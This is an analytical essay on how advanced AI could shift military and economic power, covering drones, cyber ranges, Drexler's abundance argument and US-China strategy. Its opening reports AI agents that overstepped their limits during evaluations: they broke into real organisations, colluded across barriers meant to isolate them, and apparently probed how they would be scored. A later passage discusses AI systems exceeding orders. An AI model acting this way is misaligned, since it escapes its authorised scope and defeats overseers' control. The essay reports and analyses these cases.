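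Developers had serious trouble keeping AI agents within bounds in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

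Drexler's critics can point out that the agents in the July attack had a bounded assignment and went far beyond it. They also cooperated on an improper goal despite barriers intended to separate them, which is the kind of collusion his architecture is meant to prevent. If a leading AI developer can't isolate its agents during a test, a water company or a ministry may not be able to either.

Drexler can reply that METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. That is more like cheating in an exam than struggling to survive, and it fits his view that such behaviour comes from training rather than a basic drive. He can also say that these were many agents from one developer with an open channel between them, while his design uses rival models under separate monitors. That is a fair distinction, but *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes no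 test of his design on anything like this scale. The incidents do show that someone has to enforce the limits on an agent's task as well as set them.

Competition may also erode the human part of the design. People choose and review slowly, so they will always be tempted to let machines do more of it. The software company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its code review to machines when output surged. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen with far more important decisions.

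Unreliable AI would also be a danger to anyone plotting a coup. A leader who has replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems has few people left to stop those systems if they exceed their orders. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and end up handing power to the AI. If engineers make AI dependably obedient, they will also remove this deterrent.

In Drexler's architecture, people choose the plans, but it doesn't specify which people. It would work as well for one general as for an elected parliament. A country could require several officials from independent institutions to approve any use of AI against its own citizens, and build that requirement into the systems' permissions. If ten officials had to agree, and each had an independent 20% chance of refusing an illegal order, the order would get through about 11% of the time. It would be much more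 likely to get through if the person giving it had appointed all ten.

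## How productive capacity becomes military power

A country with an army of obedient machines still has to defeat other armies. To do that, it has to design weapons, change them when the enemy finds an answer, build enough of them, and get them to the right place with a sensible plan. It can also attack through computer networks, using software as the weapon. AI could speed up all of this, but the evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

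### Designing and changing weapons

Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years to get from concept to deployment, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the US Army War College. Officials fix the requirements early and then hold a series of reviews meant to reduce risk. As Amdahl's law implies, an army that uses AI only to speed up design will still have to wait for testing and reviews.

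Some weapons already use AI. By early 2025 Ukrainian forces had begun using Bumblebee drones, which can steer themselves in the last part of an attack, and by that spring they had flown more than 1,000 combat missions. But their use is not evidence that AI helps engineers design new drones faster. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler lists autonomous weapons among the technologies that have run into unexpected delays and describes progress in AI for mechanical design as slow.

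A weapon loses much of its value once the enemy learns to jam it or hide from it. If the enemy needs *c* weeks to find a countermeasure, and the designers then need *r* weeks to get around it, the weapon works for this share of the time:

*c / (c + r)*

If the enemy takes 12 weeks and the designers take 4, the share is 75%. If every change has to go through a five-year programme, the share is about 4%. Real countermeasures are rarely as complete as the formula assumes, but it shows why relative speed matters. If AI makes both sides in the first example twice as fast, the share stays at 75%.

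Engineers can change a weapon within weeks only if they hear from the front what went wrong and are allowed to fix it without a new round of approvals.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Russia's Lancet is a drone that dives into its target and detonates its warhead. Its operators send reports directly to the maker, ZALA. When they complain of short range or weak explosives, Ruzic writes, ZALA's engineers respond within weeks. The engineers have improved the antennas, the warhead and the video link.

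Each Lancet drone costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers had documented about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024, or roughly 100 a month since Russia's full-scale invasion. Russia claims that 77.7% hit their targets. Neither the strike count nor the hit rate is very reliable, because trackers can count only recorded strikes and the hit rate comes from the side that fired the drones.

The economic conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact hit rate, though. At 77.7%, a $35,000 drone costs about $45,000 per hit. If only a third of the drones hit, each hit costs $105,000. The targets include self-propelled guns and air-defence launchers, which often cost several million dollars. A hit doesn't always destroy the target, and these figures leave out the cost of the crew and the second drone that finds the target. Even so, Russia would have to be exaggerating the hit rate enormously for the Lancet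 to be a bad buy.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls this combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass". He gives an example from the Red Sea in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, fired drones costing perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 at American ships, which shot them down with $2 million missiles, 40 to 100 times the price of the drones. A rich country can afford that against a militia, but it would soon run out of missiles against China.

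The numbers in Ukraine are far larger. Britain's defence readiness minister reported that British drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. Horowitz says Russia and Ukraine are producing millions of drones, but gives no breakdown. He also notes that none of this requires a frontier model. The war is therefore good evidence for fast adaptation and cheap production, but it provides little evidence of what the most advanced AI would add.

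Ukraine adapts at least as quickly as Russia. Volunteers raise money for a specific need within days, and software developers work close to the units that use their programs. Brave1, a state-backed scheme, moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. Ruzic considers Ukraine's military AI system the fastest-adapting in the world but doubts that a country at peace could copy it, because people accept the risks only when their country's survival is at stake.

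His main conclusion, that scarcity made Russia's forces more lethal than Western procurement would have, goes beyond his evidence. He gives no hit rates for Western weapons under the same conditions, and he concedes that Russian secrecy hides the failures. Fast adaptation also didn't bring either army a quick victory. The formula would predict that result when both sides speed up.

### Building in large numbers

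To produce far more weapons, a country needs factories that can switch products and a supply of every part. A shortage of one part, such as a chip for drones or gears for robots, can limit production. Russia's Lancet attack drone contains smuggled Western components, including Nvidia computer modules, and other governments disrupt its production when they intercept these parts.

Countries have expanded arms production very quickly before. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War broke out, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) attributes such surges largely to cheap electricity, which had made mass production possible. In the Second World War, the United States built more than 250,000 planes, more than Britain and Germany combined.

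The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that AI's most important military effects may depend on which country uses it to make its arms industry radically more efficient. He adds that this would require settling political and organisational disputes, for which a better model may be little help. For example, an army with a new way of using drone swarms still needs factories to build the drones and agreement on who will fly them.

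### Attacking through computer networks

Software doesn't have to be made in a factory, so a lead in AI could become a military advantage sooner in cyber operations than anywhere else. For that to happen, the AI would have to break into defended systems undetected, and the damage would have to last long enough for other forces to exploit it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures part of this with simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

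In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole 32-step attack in "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI also found that it succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

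With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The longer trend is more convincing. AISI estimates models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten both trends, and did so well on the longest tasks that the test can no longer measure them properly.

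The ranges are easier than a real war. The networks are small, and the attacker starts with access to them. According to AISI, they also lack active defenders and any penalty for setting off an alarm, both of which a military network should have. But AI agents broke into a real company in the July attack on Hugging Face, so the results apply to some extent outside the laboratory.

Defenders also gain from the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several of them to look for mistakes in a copy of its research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real faults. Rivals also catch up. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in cyber tests. Its later measurements, made before Mythos Preview, showed smaller gaps.

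Fearon expects cyberattacks to make generals less confident about almost any complicated operation. When a radar fails, they can't tell whether the enemy hacked it or it broke on its own. If both sides worry about this, starting a war becomes riskier. But if only one side can find every intruder in its own systems and disable the other's communications, it could gain a large advantage in conventional fighting, at least for a while.

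### Supplies and plans

Horowitz thinks the simplest military use of AI is in logistics and paperwork. A model could plan supply routes, predict which engines will need spare parts and fill in purchasing forms. It could also combine reports from many sensors and suggest options to a commander. These uses only help if stock records are right, trucks are available, and officers notice when the advice is bad. Horowitz warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an algorithm more than they should.

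The US military's Project Maven has used AI to label objects in drone video since before 2018. More recently, the Department of War has planned to put commercial language models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. The opinion piece *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that such systems will influence which options commanders see, and that an enemy could exploit this by corrupting the data. It offers no measurements of whether AI has sped up supply deliveries or improved decisions.

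### Armies have to reorganise

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It had the best battleships in the world, so it used the carrier's planes to spot targets for them. The Japanese and American navies treated the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack by itself, and transformed naval warfare.

This example supports Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy equipment and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. These changes are hardest when the innovation threatens what an armed force sees as its main task or lowers the status of the people in charge. An air force run by fighter pilots, for instance, may be slow to replace fighters with drones.

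*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it should spread quickly and narrow the gap between countries. If the important uses need secret military research or enormous amounts of computing, the countries that get them first will keep a larger advantage. Horowitz's example of the second case is stealth aircraft, which were expensive and had no civilian market.

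Critics dispute how he measures organisational capacity. In an exchange on H-Diplo | ISSF, a forum for international relations scholars, they object that he uses a terrorist group's age to judge its flexibility, and they propose using its size instead. If nobody agrees how to measure an army's ability to change, it is hard to forecast which army will make good use of AI.

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to spread through armed forces slowly, as electricity did. Practical generators appeared in the 1870s, but even the leading militaries didn't adopt electrical equipment widely until just before the First World War, and radar, perhaps electricity's most important military use, came in the 1940s. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. If AI follows the same timetable, counting from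 the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s.

Ding and Dafoe also disagree with the idea that commercial technology evens out military power, because buying equipment isn't enough to electrify an army. Before the First World War, the Russian military trained scientists and sponsored research on electricity, but Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian orders sent by radio, and they took 100,000 Russian prisoners. General backwardness can't fully explain Russia's weakness in military electrification, since Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which depended on a narrower set of skills.

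That comparison covers only two countries and one general-purpose technology, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that countries may now adopt technology faster. AI may also be able to write training manuals and help officers redesign supply systems, which electricity couldn't do. But the 2050s estimate is about reorganising a whole army, and the weeks-long cycles in Ukraine show only that soldiers under pressure can adopt particular devices very quickly.

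### Nuclear weapons

North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that could hardly have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, because it could destroy cities without first defeating an army. A much larger American economy or a much better American army doesn't change that.

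To escape this threat, an AI-equipped state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop them all from arriving. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is about 37%. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each. It could never rehearse the whole attack, so it would have to trust its own estimate of that rate.

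The rival can also respond by building decoys, moving its launchers at random and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could try to smuggle bombs into enemy cities or send them underwater. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

Fearon's argument is strongest where national survival is at stake. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can hold out against a stronger one. A country might not run that risk for a small border region, and a rival with better drones could then seize the region. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them in its defense.

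### Aschenbrenner's decisive lead

In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring complete military dominance, and that a few months might be enough. In his scenario, billions of automated scientists would invent weapons day and night, and robot factories would build them by the million.

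He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when he thinks the US-led coalition had a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's dead at 292 and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000, and says the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost over 3,000.

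The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up military progress. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is at least ten times the normal rate. At ten times the normal rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 years he says the coalition had, but a lead of three months would equal only two and a half years. For a lead that short, he relies more on superhuman hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces before the new weapons exist.

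The Gulf War is good evidence that better weapons can defeat an army of equal size. But the coalition's trained crews already had guided bombs and night sights, while the lead Aschenbrenner describes begins with an AI model in a data centre. If building and adopting the new weapons takes five years, a rival two years behind will have a similar AI model before the weapons are ready. Robot factories might shorten the delay, though in Binder's model of automated growth even the first doubling of energy output takes about four years. A government could convert existing factories sooner, as Britain did in the First World War.

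Iraq also had little chance to adapt. The war lasted six weeks, and the coalition bombed for more than five of them before attacking on the ground. In Ukraine, both sides have had years to answer each other's weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons either, and the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, leaving Saddam Hussein in power.

Aschenbrenner expects the leader to overcome nuclear deterrence too. He suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. Each of these would make an attack more likely to succeed, but Fearon objects that they would all have to work together the first time, against an enemy that expected them.

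His own account of China weakens the argument further. He thinks American AI companies guard their secrets so badly that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished model. He offers this as a reason to improve security, but until the companies do so, an American president couldn't be sure that the lead existed.

### Why Drexler thinks no state can be confident of winning

Drexler starts from this uncertainty. A government racing for dominance doesn't know what its own next models will be able to do, because new methods keep changing how much computing power a given capability requires. It knows even less about its rival. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before the United States discovered it in 2023. Nobody knows how a battle between two adaptive AI systems would go, because each would face tactics its designers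 had never seen.

These doubts compound. Suppose a government is 80% sure that it will have the better models, 80% sure that its rival hasn't stolen them, and 80% sure that its weapons will work against an enemy that adapts. If the three are independent, it has only about a 51% chance of being right about all of them.

Drexler accepts that one side could eventually get so far ahead that it would clearly win. He thinks this would be especially dangerous, because a state that believed it was losing might use nuclear weapons first. For example, it could detonate a warhead high above the ocean to destroy the electronics in its rival's data centres. He concludes that states should look for safer strategies than trying to win.

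The conclusion doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. A government that can't be sure of winning may still race, as insurance against its rival winning. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same volume as Fearon's, sees a long period of uncertainty as the main danger because states may misjudge one another. Drexler also recognises that governments can misread each other's intentions, but he hopes shared doubt will make them cautious. Both reactions are possible, and leaders have often started wars with much more confidence than the facts justified.

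Drexler is more certain about the order in which capabilities will arrive. He expects secure software first, then trustworthy ways to verify what others are doing, then enormous productive capacity, and finally large-scale defensive systems, because each depends on the earlier ones. But the progress in coding that should eventually make software secure also helps models find security holes in the software people use now. A country could therefore have AI that is very good at hacking years before it has the new factories, while its power stations and hospitals still run on old code.

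## Whether abundance makes conflict less attractive

Drexler thinks that AI will create enormous wealth, and that this is a reason to share it, even though the prospect of such wealth is also a reason to race for dominance. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, he argues, half of it will be nearly as good as nine-tenths, so the difference won't be worth a war.

Drexler calls a future Paretotopian if it would make almost everyone much better off than today. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Drexler first made the case in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and then more carefully in an essay with the same title (2024).

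### Half of a much bigger total

Suppose that two states, A and B, each hold half a unit of resources and value every doubling equally. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Economists call this logarithmic utility, because the number of doublings between old holdings *h* and new holdings *H* is

*log₂(H / h)*

If the total grows by 50% and the two states split it equally, each has 0.75 units and gains about 0.6 doublings. If A takes 90% instead, B is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had before.

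If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each state 500 units, or about 10.0 doublings. If A takes 90% instead, it gets 10.8 doublings, and B is still 200 times richer than before. In his talk, Drexler points out that this growth reverses B's preference between two kinds of greed. B would rather let A keep all the new wealth than be left with a tenth of the total if growth is 50%, but would much prefer the tenth if growth is thousandfold.

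A also has to consider what happens if it tries to take 90% and fails. Suppose failure leaves it with exactly what it has today. With thousandfold growth, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

*p × 10.8 > 10.0*

so A needs odds of more than 92%. If failure costs A ten doublings, leaving it with about a thousandth of its present holdings, it needs more than 96%.

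| Growth of the total | Doublings from an equal share | Doublings from taking 90% | Odds needed if failure leaves A as it is today | Odds needed if failure costs ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | Any | 92% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 41% | 93% |
| Thousandfold | 10.0 | 10.8 | 92% | 96% |

Taking 90% instead of half is worth about 0.85 doublings in every row, so growth doesn't reduce the value of the extra share, but it does give A more to lose. This matters a great deal if A would lose only its share of the new wealth by failing. If failure would ruin A, the attempt was already a terrible bet, and abundance raises the chance of success A would need by only about four percentage points. Drexler's argument therefore adds more to the case against a risky grab for advantage than to the case against nuclear war.

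A threshold of 92% is also less reassuring if leaders misjudge their chances. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes how Russian leaders in 1904 thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance, and only if it attacked at once. Russia refused to make real concessions, Japan attacked, and Russia lost. Drexler's warning about unjustified confidence in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* doesn't remove this danger, because leaders can be confident without justification, as the Russians were.

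### One large decision or many small ones

Drexler says the argument depends on leaders facing what amounts to a single decision about the whole expansion, which he explicitly distinguishes from a series of small decisions.

A thousandfold expansion does little to deter A from trying to take more than an equal share if A can always try this year and still expect more growth the next. Suppose the total doubles ten times and A considers only the next doubling. An equal share brings A 1 doubling, while taking 90% brings 1.85. If A would lose only its share of that doubling by failing, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 54%. At 3.5% a year, Drexler's figure for typical world growth, an attempt that risks only one year's growth is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 6%.

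He also wants leaders to judge the outcome from their current position. Most people would try harder to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, even though logarithmic utility treats the two as equal. That makes his case stronger than the table suggests, but only at the start, because a state that has already become a hundred times richer will judge the next doubling from its new position.

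Real governments would probably face many decisions rather than one. Even if output doubled every year, as Binder thinks automated factories could eventually manage, a thousandfold increase would take ten years. In that time, governments would draw up ten budgets, and some would change leaders twice. Drexler himself says in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) that any realistic path to mutual security has to be incremental. He could reply that states might choose the path once and then follow it in small steps, but they would still need a reason to keep following it when a better option appeared.

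### Drexler's payoff matrix

*Coercive Cooperation* uses a payoff table to describe the choice facing two great powers. Each state can either cooperate, by aiming for a world in which both can defend themselves, or seek dominance.

| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 95, B gets 95 | A gets −100, B gets +100 |
| **A seeks dominance** | A gets +100, B gets −100 | "±100?" for both |

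The gap between 95 and 100 is small because Drexler assumes that dominance adds little to a state's material welfare once there is plenty for everyone. He writes that states would cooperate if they were informed, rational and had confidence in each other, and that actual states don't because they wrongly think mutual defence is impossible.

But the numbers in the table don't support cooperation. If B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking dominance. If B seeks dominance, A loses 100 for certain by cooperating. By competing, it has some chance *p* of winning, and its average payoff is

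*200p − 100*

This is better than −100 whenever *p* is above zero. So A should seek dominance whatever B does, unless rivalry is as bad as defeat, and the same is true for B. Yet both would be better off if they cooperated, since A would prefer rivalry to a payoff of 95 only if its chance of winning were above 97.5%. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Making rivalry worse than defeat doesn't solve the problem, because each state would then rather give in than fight but would hope that the other gave in first.

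More information may not make war less likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, discusses Britain in the 1930s, when ministers were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. They made repeated concessions, hoping to satisfy him. As they learned more, they became more willing to fight, because they realised he wanted more than they would ever give.

In everyday prisoner's dilemmas, people often cooperate because they expect to meet again and can punish a cheat next time. Fearon explains why this can fail between states. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim of a successful ambush can't retaliate, and neither could a state that lost everything to a rival's surprise attack.

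Cooperation therefore needs something that removes the gain from cheating. Suppose that B has some chance of discovering A's attempt early enough to compete on even terms, in which case both get an average payoff of 0. Because undetected cheating adds only 5 points, a chance of just over 5% makes cheating worse for A, on average, than cooperating. This is the best part of Drexler's case. If he is right that dominance adds so little, even fairly poor inspections could deter a state from seeking it.

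Inspections also have to reassure the state that might be cheated, which is harder. If B catches only one attempt in ten, it loses 100 each of the other nine times, so it should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that A will cheat is below about 5%. If B would catch half of all attempts, it can accept up to a 47% chance of cheating.

Drexler expects AI to make good defences and inspections possible, which would remove the +100 from the table. Whether states could put these measures in place is a separate question from whether abundance makes states want to.

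### When a state wants more than its rival

Suppose that A cares about how much richer it is than B as well as about its own wealth. Political scientists argued about such relative gains in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1988 Joseph Grieco expressed the concern in a formula:

*U = V − k(W − V)*

*V* is what a state gains, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. When *k* is 0, the state cares only about its own gain.

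At *k* = 1, a state gives the gap between the two states' gains the same weight as its own gain. In the thousandfold example, if A takes 90%, it ends up with 10.8 doublings and B with 7.6. The gap adds 3.2 to the value of success for A. If failure leaves both states where they are today, the chance of success A needs to justify the attempt drops from 92% to 71%.

The effect on the payoff matrix is much larger. Dominance is now worth 300 to A, because A gains 100 and also leads B by 200 points, while mutual cooperation is still worth 95. The chance of discovery needed to deter A rises from 5% to 68%. Drexler admits in a footnote that the small difference between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and of recovering sacred national soil.

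A state might care about relative gains because of status or security, and Drexler answers these two concerns differently. He accepts that status limits his argument but thinks abundance makes the problem less serious. In his talk, he describes a future in which billionaires stay at the top and build starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. Many people would happily accept a low rank in that world. But two governments that both want to lead the world can't both succeed, however rich they are. The 2024 essay concedes that a desire for power over others remains a problem.

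Security is a more widespread motive. In 1991 Powell argued that states can worry about a rival's lead even if they don't value being ahead for its own sake. They worry when the rival could turn its lead into a military advantage and the losses from fighting are low enough to make war tempting. A state that has become 200 times richer may still lose a war to one that has become 1,800 times richer, because the second state can build nine times as many weapons.

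In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler replies that a rival's resources are a threat only if the rival uses them against you. He thinks good defences could make a poorer state safe next to a much richer one. If so, most of the security reason for caring about relative gains would disappear. But his reply depends on defences that don't yet exist, and the 2024 essay says the subject needs more investigation.

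### Promises to share later

Leaders could make a single decision about the whole expansion only if they agreed at the start how to divide it and then stuck to that agreement. But no court can make a powerful state keep its word. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which two states that both prefer a deal to war may still fight because at least one would have reason to break the deal later.

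Powell works out when a shift in power makes such a deal impossible. Suppose B expects to become stronger next year. To stop A from attacking now, B must offer A at least as much as A expects to win by fighting. B can hand over what exists today but can only promise the rest. Once B is stronger, it can do better by breaking that promise. A foresees this, so it attacks while it still has the advantage.

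In Powell's simplest case, with patient states that value resources in proportion to their amount, A attacks if

*Δ > d / (1 − d)*

*Δ* is the increase in B's chance of winning a war, and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough to make war tempting. If it would destroy 40%, the increase has to be about 67 points, and if it would destroy half, no increase is large enough. War is therefore more tempting when it would be quick and destroy little, as a war fought through computer networks might be.

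In Powell's model, the total stays the same size. Rapid growth makes the promise harder to believe, because so little of the wealth exists when the two states make the deal. If output starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years, it totals 2,047 over the 11 years. The first year's output is less than 0.05% of that, so A would have to rely on the promise for almost everything it is due.

Doubt about whether B will keep its promise also weakens Drexler's original calculation. Suppose A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B will honour an equal split, and that otherwise B will leave A with what A has today. Trying to take 90% is then worthwhile for A if the chance of success is above 46%, instead of 92%.

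Some deals also change the balance of power, because a concession makes the other side stronger and better able to demand another. Powell's examples include the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Robot factories have the same drawback, because technology that A shares to make both countries rich also helps B build weapons.

The same problem can arise inside countries. According to Powell (2004), bargaining breaks down in economists' and political scientists' models of coups and secessionist civil wars because the parties can't credibly promise future payments while circumstances are changing rapidly. For example, generals who expect AI to make them unnecessary might not believe a government that promises them pensions.

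*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that commitment problems, more than secrecy, add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Rising states can also go to war, even though waiting would make them stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War, contrary to the standard models.

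Drexler argues that abundance gives states a motive to cooperate but doesn't make them secure. He wants each side to be able to defend itself and to check that the other isn't preparing to strike, so that it could survive a broken promise. Another optimistic essay, *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, likewise accepts that the rich may gain most from trade, provided everyone is growing fast. It assumes the parties already have technology that gives them good reason to trust their agreements.

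### Land and other things that don't grow

In his talk, Drexler says that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of great abundance. That is plausible for fish and gas, which a rich country could replace. It is less plausible for an island that controls a shipping route or that two nations both regard as part of their homeland, because AI can't duplicate the island.

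A richer state could offer more money for the island, but the owner would also want more. Suppose B values the island at half a doubling of its wealth, so A must make B 41% richer to buy it. If each state holds half a unit of wealth, the price is 0.207 units, and paying it lowers A's wealth by about 0.77 doublings. If both grow a thousandfold, to 500 units each, the price rises to 207 units and A still loses about 0.77 doublings, so the growth doesn't make the sale easier.

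Drexler also replies that people can satisfy some desires completely, and that many people can share information without using it up. Both points apply to material needs. For example, a medicine's design is just as useful to the second country as to the first. But people who have all the food, housing and medicine they want may care even more about what remains scarce, as the economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s.

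A war over the island is avoidable despite its scarcity. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can take turns, offer something else in return or even draw lots. Powell goes further, arguing that both sides should prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds. Suppose A would have a 60% chance of winning a war against B that destroyed a fifth of the island's value. On average, fighting would be worth 48% of the island's value to A and 32% to B, while the lottery would be worth 60% and 40%.

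After a lottery, the loser still has an army and can refuse to leave, so Powell treats indivisible goods as another commitment problem. Politics can make this problem worse. Powell cites the political scientist Ron Hassner, who argues that the longer a territorial dispute lasts, the more people come to see the land as indivisible. A president who had spent years calling an island sacred would struggle to give it up after losing a lottery.

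### Leaders who value wealth differently

In the talk, Drexler uses logarithmic utility for illustration, and other preferences give very different results. A leader who valued every extra unit equally would see 900 units as nearly twice as good as 500. If failure left the country with its present half unit, an attempt to take 90% would be worth making if its chance of success were above 56%. A government that wanted to settle as much of space as possible might think this way, since twice the resources would let it settle roughly twice as much.

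A leader with modest wants would be much safer. If nothing beyond a hundredfold gain mattered to them, an equal split would give them everything they wanted, and no odds would justify trying to take more. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler expects nations to prefer a share of massive benefits to risking everything for dominance. That seems likely if most of the people who would benefit also have a say in the decision.

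Leaders' interests often differ from their countries'. Fearon notes that the leaders who order a war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he leaves such cases out of his own analysis. A dictator who opened his country's factories and armies to foreign inspectors might also lose office or end up in prison, even if the deal brought his country ten doublings.

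## What the leading powers can choose to do

Governments have to choose a strategy before they know how much capacity AI will give them or their rivals. Strategists have proposed five main courses for the United States and China, and a government can follow more than one. The United States, for example, is now both racing and negotiating.

| Course | What it requires | What it risks | Policy in December 2026 |
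|---|---|---|---|
| Race for a lead | Better AI that rivals can't quickly copy | Careless development, or an attack by a rival that expects to lose | Both countries are racing |
| Threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance | Spotting the bid and stopping it in time | False alarms and escalation | Neither government has announced such a policy |
| Military restraint | Fewer commitments abroad and more investment at home | Losing access to foreign chips and minerals | The US has adopted the light regulation but not the military restraint |
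| Agree on the pace of frontier AI | A limit that both sides can measure | Secret cheating | Talks about risks, but no limit |
| Turn to verified defence late in the race | Secure software, inspections and very fast factories | A dangerous period before the defences are ready | Not part of the announced talks |

### Racing for a lead

After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, argued that America must stay ahead because Chinese models are responsible for recent cyberattacks and American models are the best defence. That is a good reason to give hospitals and power companies strong models, but a weaker reason to seek dominance, since defenders don't have to be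 years ahead of an attacker to find their own security holes first.

Washington's main tool for holding China back is export controls. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the H200 is the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies can buy, and they need a licence for it. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent thinks they are trying to develop their own chips and are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in presenting the controls as a success. If Chinese companies catch up, Washington will have less to bargain with.

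China's government is paying for much of that effort. In 2024 it set up its third investment fund for chips, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets fit Chan's view that the government is more interested in using AI widely than in building artificial general intelligence.

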